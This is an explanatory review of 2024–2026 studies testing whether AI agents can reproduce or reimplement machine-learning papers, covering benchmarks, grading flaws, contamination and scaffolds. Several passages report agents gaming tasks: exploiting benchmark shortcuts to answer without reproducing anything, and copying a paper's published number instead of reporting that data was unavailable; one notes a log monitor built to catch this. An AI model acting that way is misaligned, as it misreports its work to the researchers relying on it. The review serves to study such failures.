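# Can AI agents implement published papers? Five academic studies from 2025

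## From running the authors' code to writing it from the paper

A machine-learning paper describes a method in prose and equations and reports results that its authors got by running a program. Researchers who want to check those results or build on the method need the program, but often can't get it. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found official code for an average of only 19.5% of the papers accepted by leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. Without the original code, someone has to write the program again from the paper's description, which can take an expert days.

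In 2025 five academic groups tested whether language models can implement published papers, or do parts of that job. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cut a piece out of finished programs and had models write the missing piece with the paper at hand. *ResearchCodeBench* sets 212 similar tasks, according to its catalogue entry from AIMS, a Stanford laboratory. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) withheld the paper and gave the model a research question from it to answer by designing and running an experiment. PaperCoder, a system by Seo and colleagues, relies least on existing code. It takes in a paper and writes an entire repository, the full set of files that make up a program.

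All of this is *implementation from a paper*, which means writing code that does what a paper describes when some or all of the authors' code is missing. *Computational reproduction* means getting a paper's results again by running the authors' code on their data. People call both "reproducing a paper", so the two are easy to confuse. AI systems now do very well on tests of computational reproduction, but that doesn't prove they can write missing code.

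### Running code that already exists

Computational reproduction is harder than it sounds. Research code depends on outside software libraries, the authors may not have recorded which versions they used, and old versions stop working on new machines. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked at a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. The researchers completely reproduced only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data.

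The Princeton team built CORE-Bench to find out whether AI could take over this chore. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, appeared in September 2024. It covers 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, all with code in Python or R. The papers come from CodeOcean, a site where authors deposit their code and data in a working software environment. The team ran the code for each paper to make sure it reproduced the results.

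Each paper supplies three tasks, for a total of 270. At the easiest level, the AI system gets the output of a finished run and only has to find the right values in it. At the middle level, it gets a recipe that rebuilds the software environment automatically, and has to run the code. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, it gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It must install every library, work out which command to run, and find the answers in the output. A typical question asks for the accuracy of a neural network after ten rounds of training, or for a correlation shown in a plot. The system solves a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly. Scores like this, with no credit for partial success, are called *conjunctive*.

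A language model only produces text. To install a library, for example, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The *scaffold* is this software, together with the tools and instructions it supplies. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop through a scaffold, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

Siegel and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in two scaffolds on the 45 papers they had held out for testing. With AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, it solved 6.7% of the tasks on CORE-Bench Hard. With CORE-Agent, which the team made from AutoGPT in a few days by adding hints and a check on the format of answers, it solved 21%, compared with 60% at the easiest level. Agents mostly got stuck on installation, sometimes trying the same library repeatedly. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task improved GPT-4o's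 score only from 26% to 31% on the 45 papers used for development.

### From 42% to 95% with the same model

Progress over the next year was uneven. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models on the same tasks under the same conditions, tested newer models on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent and with its own general-purpose scaffold. On the project's public page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, GPT-5 scored 27% with CORE-Agent and 11% with the general-purpose scaffold. The best result with CORE-Agent was 51%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

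Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, first scored 42%, which looked like a step back. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, it scored 78%. The benchmark's makers spent three days checking the result and confirmed it in early December under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Carlini had also noticed faults in the grading. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was a single value, so a harmless difference in the last decimals counted as an error. Some questions were also so vague that the automatic grader rejected correct answers. The makers marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks as correct by hand and dropped a ninth task because its dataset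 was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed, and the makers declared the benchmark solved.

So the score more than doubled in about a week without any change to the model. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, but the same scaffold did not help every model. Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% but left Opus 4.1 almost ten points below its score with CORE-Agent. The makers were unsure why, but guessed that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed hints helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The grading errors had gone unnoticed because, when the best agents solved a fifth of the tasks, few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would wrongly reject.

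Siegel and colleagues still saw limits. They had included only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes and whose results they could reproduce themselves, and they asked for only a few specific results from each paper. The 95% is therefore a success rate on papers that were unusually easy to reproduce.

### What a solved benchmark still showed

Two studies from June 2026 revisited this work with stronger agents. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined logs of agents' work on the 45 test tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing anything in 20; four tasks had both. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

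Some of the earlier success may therefore have come too easily, but the agents could do the work. The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, and several agents built on OpenAI models solved 97%. Two agents also solved all 19 further tasks, which came mostly from engineering and physics.

Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, which counts against the guess that CORE-Agent's hints hold strong models back. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 51% with CORE-Agent, compared with 95% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming. The comparison isn't quite even, since CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes, but GPT-5.4 scored lower despite the extra time. Scores on such a test depend on both the model and the scaffold, so it is risky to credit them to the model alone.

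Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without any generative AI. The 25 sessions without the agent took about twice as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. The agent finished the work on its own in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. The five people were co-authors of the study, so they were hardly neutral, but the difference in time is large.

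Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built a test from 54 papers and 221 tasks, and removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62%. Claude Code solved every task for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Much of Codex's shortfall came from the 18% of tasks on which it produced no answer, often because an R package was missing or a file path worked only on the authors' computer.

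The same team ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both scored 100% when titles and names were visible. When the team removed them, Claude Code's score fell to 89% of tasks and Codex's to 77%. The drop raises the possibility of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's answers in a model's training data. An agent that recognises a paper might recall or infer its results without running anything. The titles and names clearly contributed to the perfect scores on CORE-Bench. But contamination probably does not explain the high scores on the new test, because Claude Code did about as well there on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones.

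Access to the paper can also make an agent less accurate. For ten of the 221 tasks, the data or code was unavailable, and the correct response was to report that. Without the paper, both agents did so every time. When they could read it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks dropped to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. Kon and colleagues guard against this in EXP-Bench with a monitor that searches the agent's logs for signs that it opened the paper.

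### Writing code that is missing

In computational reproduction, the authors have already written the program, and the agent mostly repairs it. Having that program seems to help a lot. In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, agents that found and fixed the cause of a fault in the authors' code got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that abandoned the code and wrote their own. The gap was just as wide on the 26 papers where different runs had tried both approaches. An agent that gives up on the original code is probably already struggling, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap. But even the agents that wrote their own code had the original to consult.

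*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) barred agents from using the authors' code. The OpenAI team chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave agents each paper with some clarifications from its authors. The agent writes a program from scratch, and the team runs it on a fresh machine. Grading follows a *rubric*, a list of separately graded requirements, which the team developed with an author of each paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, weighted by importance, covering whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether its results match the paper's. Because grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, the team used a *model judge*, a language model that grades in place of a person. Measured against human grading, it reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.83 out of 1. The best agent in the main test, built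 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1. These results are for models available in early 2025, and the team warned that later models might have been trained on the authors' published code. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the requirements about code and never runs the program. Under the same scaffold, o1 scored 43% on Code-Dev and 24% on the full test. The two scores were only weakly correlated, so code that satisfies a judge may well fail to reproduce the paper's results.

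Yan and colleagues thought that PaperBench was too hard for the agents of the day, and they objected to its reliance on a model judge alone. Like Xiang and colleagues, they kept most of the *reference code*, the authors' released program, which serves as the standard of correctness. They removed the body of a function, a self-contained piece of the program, and had the model write this *masked function* again. *Unit tests* then run the new function on set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The tests give a definite result, but the method works only where the authors have released code, and the surrounding program gives the model a good deal of information. Seo and colleagues wanted to help where no code exists. In that case a grader has no original outputs to compare against, so a model judge or a person has to assess the work.

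| Study | What the model receives | What it must produce | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciReplicate-Bench, Xiang and colleagues | The paper's description of one algorithm, the function's inputs and outputs, the full paper and works it cites, and the surrounding repository | One function | Ten test cases per task; automatic comparison with the reference code; a language model that helps compare the steps of reasoning |
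| LMR-Bench, Yan and colleagues | The paper, the repository with one or more masked functions, and instructions | The masked functions | About three unit tests per task; a model judge |
| ResearchCodeBench, as described by AIMS | The paper and the code file around the gap | The missing piece of code | Tests prepared for the benchmark |
| Paper2Code, Seo and colleagues | The paper only | A whole repository | Model judges, with and without the reference code; authors of the original papers |

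## Writing one missing piece of code: SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench and ResearchCodeBench

Filling a gap in a finished program is a much smaller job than reproducing a whole paper, but the models of 2024 and early 2025 still failed more than half of the tasks in SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench, and did no better on ResearchCodeBench. Much of the evidence suggests that success depended on whether the model could see the surrounding code and run its own, though the studies mostly attribute the failures to the models' understanding of the papers or to the papers themselves.

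### From a passage of LaTeX to ten test cases

Xiang and colleagues took 100 functions from the code of 36 papers published in 2024 on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Preparing each paper took about 12 hours. An annotator got the paper's code running, matched each algorithm in the paper to the code that implements it, and moved that code into its own function. The annotator also removed any randomness, so that the same input always gives the same output.

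The missing function might, for example, compute a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The model gets the passage that describes the loss in LaTeX, the markup language researchers use to write equations, along with the function's name and a description of its inputs and outputs. It can also consult the rest of the paper, the cited works and the repository. After the model writes the function, the benchmark's software puts it back into the program and runs it on ten inputs from the paper's datasets. The task is passed only if all ten outputs match those of the reference code. The share of tasks passed is the *execution accuracy*.

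A paper and everything it cites won't fit into one prompt, so Xiang and colleagues built Sci-Reproducer, a system of two agents. The Paper Agent can open a section of the paper, search the whole text or search a cited work. It then writes a report on whatever the LaTeX passage leaves out. The Code Agent reads this report, looks up files and functions in the repository, searches the web, and runs its code to check for errors. The team switched each agent on and off to find out what it contributed.

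| Setting | Tasks solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its reasoning graph accuracy | Syntax error rate, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 7% | 0.74 | 80% |
| Paper Agent only | 5% | 0.74 | 83% |
| Code Agent only | 32% | 0.78 | 29% |
| Both agents | 39% | 0.79 | 25% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 39% was the best result of any model. The 7% is less informative than it looks because, without the Code Agent, the model never saw the repository and had to guess what the program's other functions were called and how they worked. Four in five of those answers had errors that kept them from running.

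The Code Agent also produced most of the improvement for the other models. Across the eight configurations tested, it raised average execution accuracy from about 5% to 21%, and adding the Paper Agent raised it to 23.5%. Claude gained seven points from the Paper Agent, and no other model gained more than three.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, benefited less from the system. Over the 100 tasks, it opened files in the repository 25 times on average, compared with 210 for the models without such training. It gained 13 points from the two agents, while the others gained 21. Xiang and colleagues call this overthinking. But their three "reasoning" configurations were all o3-mini at different levels of effort, so the result may not apply to reasoning models in general.

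### What reasoning graph accuracy measures

Xiang and colleagues devised *reasoning graph accuracy* to distinguish a model that misread the algorithm from one that understood it but made a slip in the code. Execution accuracy can't make this distinction. The model must divide its function into steps and put a comment above each one explaining which part of the paper's description it implements. Each step becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins two steps if the second uses a variable that the first defined or last changed. The annotators drew the same kind of graph for the reference code.

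GPT-4o then reads both sets of comments and matches the steps. An edge in the reference graph counts as matched if both its ends do and the model's graph has a corresponding connection. The score adds up the weights of everything that matched:

S = Σ (weights of matched nodes) + Σ (weights of matched edges)

A node weighs more if its code is more complex, measured by its lines, function calls, arithmetic and variables. An edge's weight is the product of the weights of the two nodes it connects. Suppose the reference code compares sentences, rescales the scores and keeps the five highest. A model that omits the last step gets credit for the first two nodes and the edge between them.

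Models averaged 0.73 on this measure without any agent, while solving about one task in twenty. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models understand the algorithms but struggle to implement them. That is plausible, but the measure is weak evidence for it. GPT-4o matches steps using only their comments, and the model is prompted to derive those comments from the LaTeX passage. A model can therefore match a step by paraphrasing the paper in a comment, even if the code below it does something else. Only the edges depend on the code. This may be why Claude's score rose only from 0.74 to 0.79 while the number of tasks it solved rose more than fivefold.

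### Do gaps in the papers cause the failures?

With both agents, about a quarter of the answers still had syntax errors, mostly because they misused other parts of the repository. Slightly under a quarter passed. The remaining half ran but gave the wrong output. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems for research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn of code that implements the wrong algorithm but still runs, so no error message alerts the user.

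Xiang and colleagues write that failures were "largely caused by missing or inconsistent algorithm descriptions" in the papers. They compared every description with the reference code and sorted the missing details into four kinds:

- settings, such as a batch size, a threshold or the number of clusters;
- protection against numerical trouble, such as a small constant that prevents division by zero;
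- implementation logic, such as how to split the data or format the input;
- coding strategy, such as when to stop training early or what to keep in memory.

A model can often find the settings elsewhere in the paper, in a cited work or in the repository. For the other three kinds, it needs to know how people usually write such code.

The team then gave three models the missing details and ran Sci-Reproducer again. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22% to 47%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 17% to 22% and o3-mini at low effort from 18% to 22%, gains that could be chance on 100 tasks. Even for DeepSeek-V3, the details fixed only about a third of the failures, so "largely" is too strong. Missing detail was a major obstacle for one model, and the other two evidently had further problems that the extra information didn't solve. Some tasks probably combine several obstacles, and removing only one of them wouldn't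 change the score.

The annotators identified missing information by looking at the authors' code, so adding it to the prompt showed the model which choices those authors happened to make. Some of these choices are arbitrary. If a paper omits the small constant that its code adds before taking a logarithm, a model that picks another sensible constant has implemented the paper correctly but may still fail the test. Xiang and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, a standard loss function. A programmer can use the version built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, or write it by hand. The two may produce slightly different outputs, so an exact comparison with the reference code can reject either one. *CORE-Bench Hard* also had grading errors, which its makers had to correct by hand.

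In one astronomy example, the differences were large. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce thirteen papers from *Nature*, eleven of which contained at least one ambiguity that left more than one way to proceed. In a closer study of one result, twelve workable analyses gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one of them recovered the published value of about 2.70. An agent that followed the paper faithfully could easily have missed that value, though this doesn't make the value wrong.

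Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, go further than Xiang and colleagues and treat unstated knowledge as the main bottleneck in automated reproduction. Some details are left out of a paper because related papers cover them, and their system, PaperRepro, looks for these in the code of cited papers. It looks for the know-how that comes from running the code in its own error messages and results, and for the habits of a research community in clusters of similar projects. On 40 test papers, its programs came within an average of 10% of the official code's performance, closer than the strongest competing system.

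That is good evidence that the extra sources help, but weaker evidence about what the papers leave out. Li and colleagues count a decision as unstated knowledge if a given agent can't settle it from the paper alone but can with all the other material, so a detail that the paper states clearly but the agent misreads also counts. Learning from error messages also fixes ordinary bugs, which are unrelated to gaps in the paper.

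### Twelve tasks out of 28

LMR-Bench is smaller, with 28 tasks that Yan and colleagues made from 23 papers on language models. They chose papers that explain their methods clearly and in enough detail. If gaps in papers were the main problem, scores should be much higher than on SciReplicate-Bench. They are only a little higher, although the two tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

The team tested three OpenAI models in two ways. In the first, the model got a single prompt with the paper's text, the file with the missing code, and related code from other files. In the second, it worked as an agent in OpenHands, a general-purpose programming scaffold, and got only a folder with the paper and the repository. The table shows for how many of the 28 tasks each kind of grader accepted the answer as fully correct.

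| Model and setting | Unit tests | Model judge | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, one prompt | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini, one prompt | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenHands | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini, OpenHands | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The best models passed the unit tests on 42.9% of tasks with one prompt, and the agents passed on between 25% and 35.7%. A single task is worth 3.6 points, and only five tasks separate the best score from the worst, so the ranking of the models means little.

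All three models did worse as agents on LMR-Bench's unit tests, whereas Sci-Reproducer's agents improved every model's results on SciReplicate-Bench. Much of the difference comes from what code the models were given at the start. SciReplicate-Bench showed models none of the repository unless an agent fetched it. LMR-Bench put the relevant code in the plain models' prompt, so its agents had to search for code that the plain models already had.

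Whether OpenHands helped or hurt also depends on the grader. With OpenHands, o4-mini solved two fewer tasks according to the unit tests, one more according to the human graders and three more according to the model judge. Over all six rows, the unit tests accepted 61 answers, the human graders 52 and the judge 31. The judge compares an answer with the reference code, and Yan and colleagues think it often rejects correct code that is written differently. When the judge and the human graders disagreed, the judge was nearly always the one that rejected the answer. The team reports the rate of agreement between the judge and the human graders as 62.5% in one place and above 70% in another, and both figures are too low for the judge to replace a person. Unit tests can instead accept wrong code, because each task has only about three of them and a function that passes may still fail on other inputs.

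The agents failed the unit tests in 58 of 84 attempts. Yan and colleagues attribute 43.1% of errors to incomplete comprehension, 27.6% to fragile code and 13.8% to trouble finding information in other files, which would correspond to 25, 16 and 8 of those failures. The rest involved garbled text from the paper's PDF or confusion over the model's instructions and safety rules.

"Incomplete comprehension" covers two different problems. Sometimes the paper only implied a detail, such as when to stop a loop. At other times the model got wrong something the paper states outright, as in a task on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, DPO calculates a number *h*, which shows how much more strongly the model prefers the better answer than a fixed reference model does. The loss is −log σ(β*h*), where σ maps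 any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a setting, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. OpenHands with o4-mini got the structure right but divided by β instead of multiplying. The code still runs without an error, but with β at 0.1, the number inside σ is a hundred times too large.

The DPO paper gives the formula, so missing information can't explain the mistake. DPO dates from 2023 and its code is public, so o4-mini's training data very probably included it, but the model still made the mistake.

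### ResearchCodeBench and the value of the paper

ResearchCodeBench (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) contains 212 tasks drawn from the code of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025. The study gave 32 models one attempt at each task. The models couldn't search the repository, run anything or correct themselves, so the results describe single completions rather than agents.

Longer gaps count for more in the score. If there are three gaps of 2, 3 and 15 lines, a model that fills only the two short ones solves two tasks out of three but scores 25% (5 lines out of 20), while a model that fills only the long one scores 75%. The best model scored under 40% on this scale, but the share of tasks it solved may differ, so the score can't be compared directly with those from the other two benchmarks.

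Of the three benchmarks, ResearchCodeBench treats contamination most carefully. Xiang and colleagues chose papers from 2024, and Yan and colleagues chose papers going back five years. Hua and colleagues compared each repository's start date with each model's training cutoff. Thirteen of the 20 repositories began after January 2025, the latest cutoff of any model, and every model scored lower on those thirteen papers than on the full set.

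Models may have done better on the older papers because they had seen the code. The newer papers could also be harder, and a drop in every model, whatever the date of its training data, fits that explanation at least as well. The repositories all date from December 2023 or later, so if models trained only on earlier data show the same drop, contamination can't be the reason.

Another experiment suggests that the strongest models weren't simply reciting code from memory. When Hua and colleagues took the paper away, top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost up to 30 points, which is most of a score that was below 40% to begin with. Smaller models lost nothing, and some did better without the paper, perhaps because the long text distracted them. The large effect is consistent with the small contribution of the Paper Agent in Sci-Reproducer, where the model always had the passage that describes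 the algorithm and the agent only added to it.

### The same kind of test in 2026

All these scores come from models that are now well behind the best. The closest thing to an update is *MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 624 masked functions from 285 papers, some on machine learning and the rest from other sciences. The code is in Python, R and C or C++, and each function has about seven unit tests. From one prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 59.9% of the functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55.6%. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 solved 88.8%. On the 167 computer science functions, which most resemble the 2025 tests, its score rose from 62% with one prompt to 86% in Claude Code.

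Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from the prompt, which includes the relevant formula and a guide matching the paper's symbols to variables. But the jump from 55.6% to 88.8% happened with the same model on the same tasks. Xia and colleagues attribute it to the agent's ability to open other files, write its own small tests, and fix what fails. Their error analysis is consistent with this. The largest group of errors, at 33%, was code that didn't suit the software environment, such as a call to a function missing from the installed version of a library. Misunderstood algorithms accounted for 19% and gaps in scientific knowledge for 9%.

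The results for C and C++ show this more clearly. From one prompt, no model solved more than 6 of the 44 functions, and most models, strong or weak, solved exactly 5, whereas Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code solved 35. The uniform scores from one prompt suggest that the same obstacle in the set-up held the models back, rather than a lack of skill.

Six specialists with access to books and the internet solved 26 of 30 sample problems (86.7%). That is too few problems to rank people against the agent, but the two are clearly close. Contamination is a bigger worry. Xia and colleagues kept the final tests from the agents, but they describe no check on whether the models had trained on the original code, and no measure to stop an agent from looking it up online. Sonnet 4.6 had the same training in both settings, so memory from training is unlikely to explain the jump by itself, but a search for the original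 code could.

If the 88.8% figure is accurate, it also suggests that gaps in the papers explain only some of the failures. The agent's descriptions were no more complete than the plain model's, yet it wrote a working function in almost nine cases out of ten. It could get details such as the shape of the data or a numerical convention from the neighbouring code, which an agent writing a whole repository doesn't have.

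## Generating a whole repository: PaperCoder

PaperCoder, which Seo and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, works only from a paper's text. Its reported results look far better than those of the gap-filling studies, with ratings of about 3.7 out of 5 and approval from 92% of human judges. But most of these results come from people or models reading the code, and the code does much worse when someone runs it.

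### Plan, analyse, write

Seo and colleagues describe the task as a function M that turns a paper R into a repository C = {c₁, …, cₙ}, where each c is a file. The simplest M is a single prompt, but a model that gets the whole job at once writes a small program, with fewer than two files on average. PaperCoder averages seven. It works in three stages, and each stage uses the output of the earlier ones:

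P = M_plan(R)

A = M_analysis(R, P)

C = M_code(R, P, A)

The plan P has four parts, {o, d, l, g}, which the model writes one after another:

- *o*, the overall plan, lists the methods and experiments to implement, including the data processing, the training objective and the evaluation.
- *d*, the architecture design, lists the files and has diagrams of the program's classes and of how its parts call one another.
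- *l*, the logic design, sets the order in which to write the files and describes what goes into each.
- *g* is a configuration file with settings such as the learning rate, which a researcher can change without touching the code.

In the analysis stage, the model takes each planned file fᵢ and writes a specification aᵢ, which covers the file's inputs and outputs, the other files it depends on, and any constraints from the paper. Then it writes the files in the order that *l* gives:

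cᵢ = LLM(T(R, P, fᵢ, aᵢ, {c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁}))

T is the prompt template. The prompt for the fifth file includes the four finished ones, so a training script can call the data loader by its actual name. Seo and colleagues call the stages agents, but PaperCoder sends its prompts in a fixed order rather than acting in a loop, and it never runs the code. With o3-mini at high effort, all 90 papers in the main test cost only $77.

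The team added the parts one at a time on 30 papers to see what each contributed. A model judge rated the code from 1 to 5, both with and without the authors' own code for comparison.

| What the model works from | Rating with reference code | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, in one prompt | 3.28 | 4.30 |
| + overall plan | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| + architecture design | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| + logic design | 3.60 | 4.50 |
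| + configuration file | 3.66 | 4.45 |
| + analysis (all of PaperCoder) | 3.72 | 4.73 |

With the architecture design, the rating fell below that of the single prompt. Seo and colleagues attribute the drop to the design naming the files without giving an order, so the model may write a file before the one it depends on. The rating recovered after the logic design, which fits this explanation. But ratings vary by about half a point from paper to paper, so the smaller changes could be chance.

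Mistakes in the plan also carry over into the code. On another set of 30 papers, the rating of the code rose from 3.39 to 3.89 when the model checked and revised its plan and analysis.

### What a rating of 4.7 means

The main test, Paper2CodeBench, contains 90 papers from three leading conferences in 2024. Seo and colleagues took papers with released code and dropped those whose code was longer than 70,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. GPT-4o then rated the remaining repositories, and the team kept the top 30 from each conference. Papers with such short, highly rated code may be easier to implement than the papers PaperCoder is meant for, which have no released code.

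The judge is o3-mini at high reasoning effort. It lists the components the program should have, criticises how the generated code handles each one, sorts the flaws by severity and gives an overall rating. The team averages several ratings, typically eight. The judge always sees the paper, and in evaluations with reference code it also sees the authors' repository. Evaluations without reference code match the cases that matter most to Seo and colleagues, where only the paper is available.

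PaperCoder averaged 3.68 to 3.83 when evaluated with reference code, depending on the conference, and 4.73 to 4.77 without it. The original authors' repositories scored 4.80 to 4.84 without reference code. Seo and colleagues conclude that PaperCoder performs comparably to the original authors, since the difference isn't statistically significant.

A likelier explanation is that the ratings are too near the top of the scale to show a difference. The authors' repositories have 122 functions on average and PaperCoder's have 35, yet their ratings are almost the same. ChatDev, a general-purpose system for writing software, was rated at least 4.0 without reference code but no more than 3.0 with it.

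Later work supports these findings. *PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) reran PaperCoder on all 90 papers and got ratings of 3.65 with reference code and 4.56 without, roughly matching the original ratings. But when Liu and colleagues removed one component from their own system, its rating without reference code rose from 4.57 to 4.72, while its rating with reference code fell from 4.38 to 4.11. They conclude that judging from the paper alone can reward a repository for looking complete. *HiRAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also identifies limitations in this kind of scoring and offers a more detailed version. When Liu and colleagues applied that version to PaperCoder, the rating changed little, to 4.54.

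Ratings that use reference code are more informative but still too high. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the generated program scored 3.75 even though it returned a constant response where a model should have processed images and text.

When Seo and colleagues deleted the methodology section from 30 papers, PaperCoder's average score fell from 4.26 to 3.75. They take this as evidence that precise descriptions matter. But PaperCoder scored about the same on the full benchmark, where the papers were complete. Although other sections surely repeat some of the method, a good measure of faithfulness to the method should fall further when most of its description is gone.

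Liu and colleagues sorted 2,561 of the judge's written criticisms from the PaperCoder runs. In 28%, the main complaint was that the code weakened or simplified the algorithm, and in another 12% a core component was missing. For example, one paper describes a network layer built from many elements, one for each valid way of grouping a set of indices. PaperCoder's code included only one grouping, leaving out most of the layer.

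### The same model as writer and judge

Since o3-mini wrote the code and rated it, its ratings might be biased towards its own style. In response to this concern, Seo and colleagues report that its ratings correlate with human rankings, at 0.78 when o3-mini was given reference code and 0.73 when it wasn't. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the code for 30 papers, and its ratings correlated with o3-mini's at 0.73.

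This is a good reply for the ranking of systems, because the competing systems also used o3-mini by default and a bias towards its own code would have helped them too. But a correlation shows only that two judges put the repositories in a similar order, and it would be just as high if one judge added a point to every rating. It therefore doesn't establish how good a 4.7 is. The reply is weakest for the comparison with the original authors' code, which o3-mini didn't write and which the bias wouldn't have helped.

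The human study has a similar limit. Seo and colleagues asked first authors to rank repositories that different systems had generated from their papers. They ranked PaperCoder's first in 22 of 25 cases, and 92% agreed that the best repository would make reproduction easier than starting from scratch. They found that the code covered 80% of the important parts of the method and 79% of the evaluation. Data processing caused many of the errors, often because the papers say little about it.

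The human judges were the papers' first authors, who are among the people best placed to judge, but they spent about 45 minutes on ten repositories, which is enough time to skim the code but not to get it running. The human scores of 4.60 and 4.76 out of 5 are converted rankings, with 5 points for first place, 3 for the middle and 1 for last. They show how often PaperCoder beat its rivals, some of which were weak, including one that was given only the paper's abstract.

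### Running the code

When Seo and colleagues ran the 90 repositories without any repairs, four finished without an error. In 51 cases the problem was a missing library or a failed import, which is usually easy to fix. On 30 papers, extra prompts about the software environment eliminated the missing-library errors.

Seo and colleagues debugged PaperCoder's programs for five papers by hand and report that they had to change an average of only 0.81% of the lines before the code ran. The shares for the five papers range from 0.29% to 2.02%, and their simple average is about 0.97%. When a model debugged the programs for ten papers, it changed 4.8% of the lines. These repairs are small, but that is little evidence that the results are right. In LMR-Bench, for example, o4-mini made a mistake in a single line by dividing by β instead of multiplying.

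The team then checked the results for the same five papers and counted four as at least partly reproduced:

- *Self-Instruct* ran smoothly and followed the paper.
- The code for a paper on cognitive behaviours reproduced the training but made a small error in reading the model's answers.
- *RADA* followed its paper closely but produced identical samples, because the paper left out some details.
- *G-Eval* worked for one of the paper's four measures and left out the other three.
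- *CoLoR* failed because of a wrong loss function, which the team blames on an oversimplified description in the paper.

Only the first is an unqualified success, and the sample favored PaperCoder. Seo and colleagues wrote the RADA and CoLoR papers. Self-Instruct and G-Eval were public before o3-mini's training cutoff in October 2023, so they were probably in its training data.

Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoReproduce*, tested PaperCoder on 13 papers, three times each. A judge with only the paper gave its code 90%, and a judge comparing it with the reference code gave it 48%. Just 18% of the programs ran. To measure the results, the team used a *performance gap*:

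gap = |P_ref − P_gen| / max(P_ref, P_gen)

P_ref is the result from the reference code, such as an accuracy score, and P_gen is the result from the generated code. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperCoder's average gap was 89%, mostly because few of its programs ran. Those that did must have had an average gap of about 40%.

Zhao and colleagues' own system, AutoReproduce, runs its code and fixes the errors. With the same model, 92% of its programs ran and its gap was 24%. It also had help from the code of related papers, but debugging and refinement made a large difference in an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, AutoReproduce's gap rose from 32% to 89%, the same as PaperCoder's. The judge's score, based on reading the code alongside the paper's key points and the reference code, fell only from 70% to 68%, so it barely reflected whether the programs worked.

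A stronger model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In their March 2026 study of unstated knowledge, Li and colleagues ran every system on Claude Opus 4.5. PaperCoder's gap averaged about 58% across ten kinds of task, ranging from 32% to 70%, while their own system, PaperRepro, averaged 10%. Experts rated PaperCoder's code 4.67 out of 10.

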